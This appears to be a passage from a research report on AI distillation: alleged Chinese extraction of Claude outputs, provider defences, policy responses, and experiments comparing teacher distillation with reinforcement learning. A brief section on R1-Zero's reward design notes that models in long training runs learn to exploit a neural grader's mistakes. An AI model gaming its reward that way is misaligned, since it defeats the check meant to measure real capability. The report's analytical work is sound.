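There are good reasons to expect the second. Developers often use many tokens to have a model filter or rewrite data, and keep only a few. When Claude grades an answer, the useful part of the exchange may be a single number. An agent on a long task may also resend the same history with every request, so a simple total counts it many times. On the other hand, the table leaves out whatever Anthropic failed to detect and whatever the same companies took from OpenAI or Google.

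### What the volume is worth

Even a reliable token count would not show how much the student model improved. Lambert points to many cases in which outputs from a particular teacher unexpectedly made a student worse, and describes finding a mixture that helps as a research problem. DeepSeek's case suggests that volume is a poor measure of dependence. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three companies accused in February, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on V4. However, DeepSeek may have collected more elsewhere, and a few well-chosen examples can matter more than many poor ones.

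CNAS instead points to the effort that well-funded companies in a cutthroat market put into these campaigns, which "would be a remarkable strategic error" if they got nothing for it. This seems right, but it shows only that the companies gain something, and the gain could be small. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers get Claude for as much as 70 to 90% below the official price. At that price, a developer short of chips would buy outputs even for a modest gain, since buying them also saves it from generating the text on its own hardware.

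Measuring directly how much distillation helps would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a current model. Smaller experiments of this kind exist and are described next, but without a full-scale one, officials and experts rely on judgement. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main factor.

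The providers are not neutral, since they compete with the companies they accuse, and only they can see the logs. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and its February post used the campaigns to argue for them, saying that the rivals' advances "depend in significant part" on American models. The exchange counts cannot establish that dependence. Osmonbekov (2026) linked the Alibaba dispute to whether a frontier developer can defend its lead at all, a question for investors in Anthropic's planned share sale. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) comes from another think tank that wants the practice stopped, but it still labels the counts as allegations by the providers and as lower bounds.

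The evidence is strong enough to accept that large-scale collection took place. Three providers reported similar activity, and the House committees cite federal investigations as well as an advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. Distillers are also paying customers, which gives a provider some reason to overlook them rather than report them. The claims about how this collection affects the lag have much weaker support.

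### What a provider can block

Anthropic refuses to serve China or the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and this has created a grey market of resellers. According to Uren, their customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. This demand would keep the resellers in business even if no AI developer bought from them. Some resellers also store their customers' exchanges and sell them as training data, so a follower can obtain frontier outputs without sending a request to a frontier provider. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to stop than direct collection.

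Identity checks raise the resellers' costs. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail. Uren expects the market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban because it is so lucrative.

Detection relies on patterns that an ordinary customer would not produce, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts. But a provider sees only part of the traffic. Many customers reach Claude through cloud platforms, and Amazon promises users of its platform that it will not share their prompts and replies with the model's developer. CNAS adds that American companies hesitate to share warning signs with each other because they are unsure what antitrust and communications-privacy law allows.

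A developer can also divert suspected distillers to a weaker model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's announcement, which explains that when Fable 5's filters flag a request as suspected distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the distiller can still train on that model's answers.

Hiding the reasoning seems to have had the largest effect so far. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic has made the full version harder to extract. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the October measures, Anthropic trained student models on both versions. A student trained on the full reasoning of Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning therefore lowered the score by nearly nine points, but the comparison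 doesn't show how much the summaries still helped.

Anthropic estimates that its new defences have cut the number of reasoning tokens extracted from its models by 90 to 99%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The estimate doesn't cover ordinary answers. Even if all extraction fell by that much, a collector on Alibaba's scale, which took 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, would still get between 15 and 380 billion, at least twice what DeepSeek needed to fine-tune R1.

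Anthropic says its defences meant turning away a meaningful amount of revenue, on traffic that ran to trillions of tokens. The defences have also forced some honest customers to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1% and the number of banned accounts in the tens of thousands. Anthropic has urged other providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to a model with weaker ones. Any model well ahead of a follower's own can serve as a teacher.

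Withholding a model from general sale would be more thorough. The US government came close to testing this in June 2026, when it put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction on Fable 5 began on 12 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had been lifted. Uren thinks the controls would probably have prevented distillation of the two models, but only because they also kept everyone else from using the models.

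### What governments have done

By late 2026, US officials and lawmakers had often complained about illicit extraction from frontier models but had enacted little to stop it. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House described "industrial-scale campaigns" and promised to share information with companies and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. On 20 November, the two House committees also recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction.

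The penalty officials discuss most is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. In June Reuters reported that the department planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Zhou writes that by mid-October the department had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation. China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

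A listing might not cut access anyway. CNAS says the department does not count answering requests over the internet as exporting a controlled item, so an American provider might still be able to serve a listed company. Zhipu was already on the list when Anthropic accused it of distillation. CNAS wants the president to close this gap with an emergency order forbidding American companies from selling model access to named foreign companies. That would give the ban legal force, but resellers would still have to be found one by one.

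Other bills would ban government use of Chinese models. One introduced in October covers federal agencies, and the Senate's draft defence bill covers the military and extends to models distilled from Chinese ones. Chinese developers would lose some customers, but these bills would not cut their access to the frontier models they learn from.

Providers also lack an easy legal case against distillation, according to the legal scholar Sokhansanj. Copyright does not protect text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship. Patents cover methods, which a distiller does not copy merely by collecting answers. Trade secret law protects only what is kept secret, and a model gives ordinary answers to anyone with an account. Breaking a provider's terms of service is not usually a computer crime, though using false identities to regain access after a ban might be. Courts can therefore punish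 fraudulent access more readily than training on a model's answers, but the developers that commit this fraud are mostly in China.

A regional ban does not affect American followers. When asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Elon Musk answered "Partly" and said that AI companies generally distill one another. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, but Lambert, in Interconnects, knows of only one prominent case before the recent Chinese ones in which a provider restricted a company's accounts for doing this.

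### What a cut would leave behind

Even if a provider blocked every new request from followers, they would still have the outputs they had already stored. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that reuse is much of the attraction, since the output of one expensive query to an American model can be used repeatedly. Customers would also keep posting frontier models' text on the web, but that text is unsorted and mostly lacks the models' reasoning, so it is a poor substitute for a targeted collection.

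Developers cut off from frontier models can still learn from open-weight models that were trained on them. CNAS points out that a capability one Chinese developer has absorbed from an American model is then available to all the others, so a cut has to hold against every developer that publishes its weights. Learning second-hand has limits, because the other developers can learn only what the first one's model absorbed, and they have to wait for its release.

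Some American developers also depend on Chinese models, as Nvidia's use of open-weight ones shows. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American followers that learn from those models would also face an access cut.

### Who depends on it most

The investor Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, argues in Interconnected that they use distillation mainly to make up for a shortage of data. He says independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax need it most. Developers inside large technology groups, such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi, can draw on data from the rest of the business, so losing access to frontier models would hurt them less.

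Xu supported this by noting that Anthropic had accused only independent companies. Anthropic's records now also include Xiaomi and Alibaba, whose campaign is the largest. Xu's conclusion could still be true, because a rich company may collect a lot from frontier models that it could do without. But most of the campaigns were aimed at collecting worked examples for a coding agent, which video, shopping or phone records are unlikely to contain.

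His other observation, that China has no real equivalent of the American companies that pay engineers and consultants to write and check training data, has held up better. One team told him that the Chinese vendors it had tried were a waste of time. CNAS cites the same gap as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation. Xu accepts that some do, but he regards a data industry as cheap and technically easy to build once there is demand for it. He therefore expects a complete cut to be a temporary setback, though he does not say how long it would last. Whether hiring and training those experts takes one month or twelve matters a good deal to an independent developer that already trails by five months.

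## Experiments that compare learning from a teacher with learning alone

The published experiments that train the same student with and without a teacher use models much smaller than today's frontier models.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an early study, examined open models trained to imitate proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. The students picked up the teacher's style and persona and followed instructions better, but they still fell short on facts, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these shortfalls. The study concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a better base model, and that a rival with an equally good base model could easily copy the rest.

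Followers now start from much stronger base models than they did then, and many teachers write out long reasoning traces, so a student can learn how to reach an answer as well as how to phrase it. Facts still seem to transfer less well than reasoning. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that relying more on the teacher during mid-training improved students' reasoning but somewhat weakened their recall of facts. Later training shrank or reversed that loss when the teacher was larger.

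### The same base model, trained two ways

The best-known comparison is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its first reasoning model. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters. In one run, DeepSeek trained the model by reinforcement learning alone, on mathematics, coding and science questions, for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or over five million attempts in total. In the other run, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning.

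| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning alone | Trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The student that learned from R1 outscored the one that learned alone on every benchmark, by a wide margin on the harder mathematics and on programming. Its AIME score was about nine-tenths of R1's 79.8%.

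One reason is that R1's examples contained the results of a search the student could not have done. DeepSeek had spent about 147,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) turning a base model of 671 billion parameters into R1. The student benefited from that work by training on 800,000 answers.

Imitation also gives the student far more feedback than learning alone does. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that a model which answers "21" and gets no reward learns that the answer was wrong, but not whether it misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake. A student that imitates a worked solution gets a correction at every token.

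The student's size matters too. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful gain on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Larger models improved a lot, and the same method took DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model to 77.9% with no outside teacher, above the distilled student's 72.6%. A follower with a large base model therefore needs a teacher less than the table suggests.

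Qwen2.5-32B could score higher than 47% with reinforcement learning. Alibaba later used the method to turn the same model into QwQ-32B, which beat R1 on some benchmarks, according to the article *Compact Reasoning*. However, Alibaba did not disclose the training data, so a teacher may have contributed.

Either student could already have learned from reasoning traces in web text. To rule this out, DeepSeek repeated the reinforcement-learning run on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before any reasoning model existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce some of this skill in a model that was not trained on a reasoning model's output.

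DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to make a small model good, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require a stronger base model and more reinforcement learning.

### When the teacher is only modestly better

R1 was much stronger than its student. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, used a much weaker teacher and got the opposite result. For most students, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same questions, and reinforcement learning had the higher average score over three mathematics benchmarks for every student but one.

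The two results are compatible if a teacher's value depends on how far ahead of the student it is and how much training text it produces. R1 was much stronger than this teacher, and DeepSeek did not limit its examples to the questions used for reinforcement learning. The experiment with the weaker teacher is the better comparison for a follower close to the frontier, although its students were even smaller than DeepSeek's.

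In practice, a follower would use both distillation and reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tried this with students of up to 3 billion parameters. Even with a modest teacher, distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

How much a teacher adds depends on whether RLVR can give a model new abilities without one, and researchers disagree about that. If RLVR only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, the base model and the teacher's examples limit how capable a follower's model can become, and losing the teacher would lower that limit. If RLVR can add abilities, a follower could replace a lost teacher with more compute.

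Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, the estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two are correct. Its pass@1 is 20%. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so its pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

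A model's pass@k can rise at low k and fall at high k. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 5% of the time. If, after reinforcement learning, it solved eight of them 90% of the time and the other two never, its pass@1 would rise from 5% to 72%, but its pass@256 would fall from almost 100% to 80%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but their base models usually solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. During a long training run on competition problems, the success rate on the training set rose from 9.9% to 42.5% for a single attempt, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 67.2%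 to 64.3%. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might get some answers by luck. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a program has to pass every test.

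The narrowing is often small, and it doesn't always happen. On MATH-500, the base model solved 96.2% of problems within 256 attempts, while versions trained with six algorithms solved between 96.4% and 97.4%. On the programming problems that Yue and colleagues list individually, the trained model solved one that its base model had not.

With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs beat its base model at every number of attempts, which Yue and colleagues take as evidence that a teacher can pass on new ways of reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues also found that distillation raised pass@k at high k more than reinforcement learning did, though it raised pass@1 less. This helps explain why combining the two methods works best. The teacher's examples widen the range of problems that the student can sometimes solve, and reinforcement learning then makes those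 successes frequent.

R1 got much of its reasoning skill from reinforcement learning on a larger base model, so the student in this comparison benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore does not show that new skills can come only from a teacher.

### Longer training and harder problems

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) questioned in *ProRL* whether the earlier runs had lasted long enough. After prolonged training, their models found strategies that the base models had not reached even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the model stopped improving or got worse after thousands of steps, and proposes fixing this with more attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues had tried a small version of this, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32. Pass@k improved slightly,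 but the base model still scored higher.

Average scores can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made some of them solvable, but the model also lost the ability to solve other problems that the base model could solve, so the average showed little or no gain. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

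The losses may also be avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a training method that protects a model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from not losing that ability, although the evidence covers just one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success shrinks exponentially with length. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts, which a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly miss. If reinforcement learning raises the rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the solution about 8% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

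Some researchers still argue that RLVR only sharpens existing skills. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model through 13 checkpoints of training. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning errors from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at every checkpoint, so the model had apparently not become better at recognizing mistakes. But its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported. A three-point accuracy gain in a small model, on problems it could already nearly always solve within 256 attempts, is weak evidence of what a large run on hard problems can do.

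On balance, RLVR can teach a model to solve problems that its base model could not solve in a few hundred attempts, but it builds on skills the base model already has in some form. Learning from a teacher broadens those skills with little compute. A follower without a teacher would need better pretraining and mid-training, or many more attempts, to get the same breadth.

### How much teacher text is enough

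A small amount of teacher text can change how a model reasons. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model as DeepSeek and trained it on only 920 examples. These were all the AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, with answers by R1. The student beat models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The examples probably taught it a more flexible way of working that drew out what it already knew, since 920 are too few to teach much mathematics.

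Training on more of a teacher's answers helps, with diminishing returns. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model on QwQ-32B's answers to 400,000 prompts, and the fine-tuned model reached 60% on AIME 2024. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Thinking Machines estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, which is roughly four points for each doubling.

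This matters for a follower that loses access after months of collecting text. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. Even DeepSeek's small collection from Claude may have come close to that, so a follower with a larger collection, like MiniMax's, would lose little if it could not collect more text of the same kind.

### Teachers that grade the student's own attempts

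A teacher can also help without writing any examples. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the task itself, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher scores every token of the attempt. Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess, reinforcement learning to playing alone and learning only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves.

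The score for each token compares the probabilities that the two models gave it:

A = log p_teacher − log p_student

If the student gave its token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely in that position. If the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did, the score is positive. When the two models give identical probabilities, the score is zero and the student can learn nothing more from this teacher.

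On-policy distillation took much less compute than other training methods in two experiments. Alibaba started with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In its own version of the experiment, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a student model's score from 60% to 70% with 9 to 30 times less compute than it estimated further fine-tuning on the teacher's text would need.

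Part of this advantage may come from the formula used to measure the mismatch between teacher and student, rather than from which model writes the text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the two separately in Llama and Qwen students and found that the formula had a clearer effect on performance. With one common formula, students did about equally well whether they trained on the teacher's text or their own.

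Losing access to frontier models would hardly affect this method. It needs the teacher's token probabilities, which followers already have to get from open-weight models or their own models.

### Older, weaker and substitute teachers

The most informative experiment about an access cut would train a student model near the frontier with last year's best teacher and with today's, then compare the results. The closest studies use smaller students and vary the teacher's strength instead of its age.

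These experiments mostly find that a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that neither the teacher's size nor its reasoning score reliably predicted how much the student improved. QwQ-32B often produced better students than teachers with 235 or 671 billion parameters. Teachers from an unrelated model family often did worse, perhaps because students find unfamiliar reasoning harder to absorb. If so, Claude may be a less suitable teacher for a Qwen model than its scores suggest. But a teacher can also be too weak. A 4-billion-parameter teacher was sometimes ineffective with a 14-billion-parameter student.

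A strong teacher helps partly because it gets more answers right. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared students trained on every correct answer from each teacher with students trained only on problems that both teachers had solved. The stronger teacher's benefit came largely from its extra correct examples, and less from better reasoning in each one. On two of the tasks, it supplied about 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples as the weaker teacher. A follower could make up part of such a difference by having a weaker teacher try each problem several times and keeping the correct answers, if that teacher can sometimes solve the problem.

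How a teacher reasons also affects how well its student learns. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. Training with the briefer teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%, probably because a small student could not follow the shortcuts. An open-weight model that shows all its reasoning may therefore be a better teacher than a somewhat stronger frontier model that shows only a summary.

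*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that a weaker model could help a stronger student even during pretraining, and that stronger teachers did not always give better results.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found a clear exception with students of under 1 billion parameters that learned to write summaries. One teacher was a reasoning model and the other was an ordinary model of the same size. The reasoning teacher scored 88.6 on a checklist of summary quality, and its students averaged 75.1. The ordinary teacher scored 68.8, and its students averaged 56.9, which was no better than the student model did without distillation.

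These results suggest that an older teacher would work nearly as well as a newer one for skills that both have, but would be a poor substitute if the newer models had a different kind of skill, as the first reasoning models did. The harm from losing access would therefore depend more on whether the leaders went on to develop skills that no available teacher had than on how many points they gained.

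### Students close to the frontier

Apart from pretraining studies, these experiments mostly use students of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and many use far smaller ones. In Epoch AI's comparison, R1's distilled students scored 72.6% on AIME at 32 billion parameters and 28.9% at 1.5 billion, so a follower's large model should learn more from a good teacher than these students did. But reinforcement learning also works much better on large models, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

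Wherever a program can recognize a correct answer, a follower near the frontier can also find many of the solutions it lacks by making more attempts. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 on a single attempt and 90.0% within 64 attempts, though AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is about three problems. A teacher that scored 85% on a single attempt could have supplied few correct answers that R1 couldn't have found alone.

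Most benchmarks are in mathematics and programming, where such checks are easy. Some results may also be specific to Qwen, the model family that many of the students belong to. Javaheri and colleagues warn that conclusions about reinforcement learning drawn from some Qwen models do not carry over to other families, so they tested several.

None of the experiments trains a student to work as an agent on tasks that take hours, which is what Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted from Claude. A teacher could be worth much more for such tasks than for mathematics, because sixty-four attempts at a day's programming take far more compute than sixty-four attempts at a contest problem, and automated tests can't always measure how good the work is.

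## Large models trained without an outside teacher

DeepSeek and Microsoft have each taught a large model to reason without giving it another developer's reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek's R1-Zero (January 2025), the forerunner of R1, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Microsoft took much the same approach with MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026), using a newer base model and longer tasks. Both models are many times larger than the students in the small experiments, so they are closer to what a follower would have to train if it lost access to frontier models.

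### How R1-Zero learned to reason

DeepSeek started from its own 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that imitating human solutions would keep the model from finding better ones. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used a short prompt to tell the model to write its reasoning between two tags and then give its answer, and deliberately gave no advice on how to reason.

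The reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code against tests. For format, it checked that the reasoning was inside the tags. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the grader because a model in a long training run learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. DeepSeek saw this happen elsewhere with a helpfulness grader, whose scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

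DeepSeek updated the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. In a group of G rollouts, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

The Olmo team's version subtracts the average and stops there. DeepSeek also divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group differ. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question, and each part of the reward is worth one point:

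| Rollout | Answer | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 2 | +1.41 |
| 2 | wrong | right | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | right | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Training makes the first rollout more likely and the fourth less likely, and does not push the other two in either direction. Once the model always gets the format right, the same four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 1. The right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so only accuracy still affects training. If three of the four answers are right, each of those has an advantage of +0.58. A rare success on a hard question therefore counts three times as much as a routine success on an easy one.

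The model's parameters then move in the direction that increases

J = mean_i [ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) ] − β D_KL

ρ_i is the probability of rollout i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clip function limits how much an update can raise the objective by changing this ratio. With ε at 0.2, for example, making a good rollout more than 1.2 times as likely doesn't raise the objective any further. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, which left the model free to move a long way from where it started.

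GRPO also saves compute. The older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

### What R1-Zero gained

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, an easier set of problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, the model soon solved 90 to 95% of the problems in the three easiest levels. It improved most on the hardest level, from about 55% to 90%.

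The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its own work, though DeepSeek had shown it no examples of doing so. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Both accuracy and answer length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

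The run took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $202,000, not counting pretraining the base model. For mathematics and contest programming, reinforcement learning without a teacher was therefore cheap for any developer that already had a strong base model and knew the method. Finding the method cost more, because DeepSeek also tried grading each reasoning step separately and searching through possible solutions as game-playing programs do, and neither worked well enough to keep.

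### Why R1 used worked examples after all

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, the main languages of its base model's training data. Its training used only questions with checkable answers, so it was also poor at following instructions about things like length and layout.

DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with several thousand cold-start examples, which it made with its own models. R1-Zero attempted varied questions, and DeepSeek kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to make a better product, since users prefer reasoning they can follow.

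The effect of each stage appears in Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of DeepSeek's paper that *Nature* published in September 2025:

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) | Aider-Polyglot (editing code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% | 12.2% |
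| R1 after cold-start examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% | 6.7% |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 25.6% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 53.3% |

The cold-start examples made the model much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but considerably worse at mathematics. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. The final R1 was only two points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME and was still behind it in science. In this case, the examples mostly improved how the model behaved as a product, and a follower could have produced them without access to anyone else's model.

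R1-Zero is much weaker evidence about long tasks. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took so long that it slowed training. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, R1 scored 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which did not go through R1's training. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

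### How Microsoft started from nothing

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model trained on both reasoning and agent work without a third-party teacher. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them code, then mid-trained it on another 3.55 trillion. The mid-training text came from the same collection as the pretraining text, with more weight on science, mathematics and code, whereas the Olmo team had outside models write much of its own.

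Reinforcement learning began with the same prompt DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. To avoid wasting compute on questions that were too hard or too easy, Microsoft had the model try each question 16 times. If it got between 5% and 80% of those attempts right, it made 112 more. Microsoft trained on the question only if the model succeeded in 10% to 80% of all 128 attempts.

To have enough suitable questions, Microsoft assembled more than five million from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competitions and commercial vendors, and added 160,000 programming problems. It limited answers to about 8,000 tokens at first, because long answers take a lot of computation and rarely help a model early in training, then doubled the limit in stages to 128,000.

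Some of R1-Zero's problems came back. The model began to mix languages as its answers grew longer, which made training unstable, so Microsoft reduced the reward for every non-English word in the reasoning. Microsoft also tracked how varied the model's word choices were. If they became too uniform, it relaxed the limit on how much an update could favour unusual tokens. This was meant to preserve variety, because a model that loses it can solve fewer problems when given many attempts at each.

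Early training runs also collapsed, because small numerical differences built up between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them. Microsoft recovered by self-distillation. It collected about a million successful reasoning traces from the failed run, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them, and resumed reinforcement learning. Microsoft used the same procedure to transfer what one model had learned to the next base model. A developer that works this way has to train without cold-start data only once, because its earlier models supply that data for later ones.

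Mixing traces from several strong versions of the model late in training gave better results than using traces from the final version alone, probably because the mixture was more varied. Traces from very early versions made results worse.

### Learning to work as an agent

To teach the model software engineering, Microsoft started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub. It kept the 4.87 million that were linked to a reported problem and met other criteria, such as including both new code and new tests. An AI agent then tried to rebuild each project so that its tests would run. After all the checks, 265,617 tasks from about 94,000 projects remained. In each task, the model had to change the code so that failing tests passed without breaking anything else.

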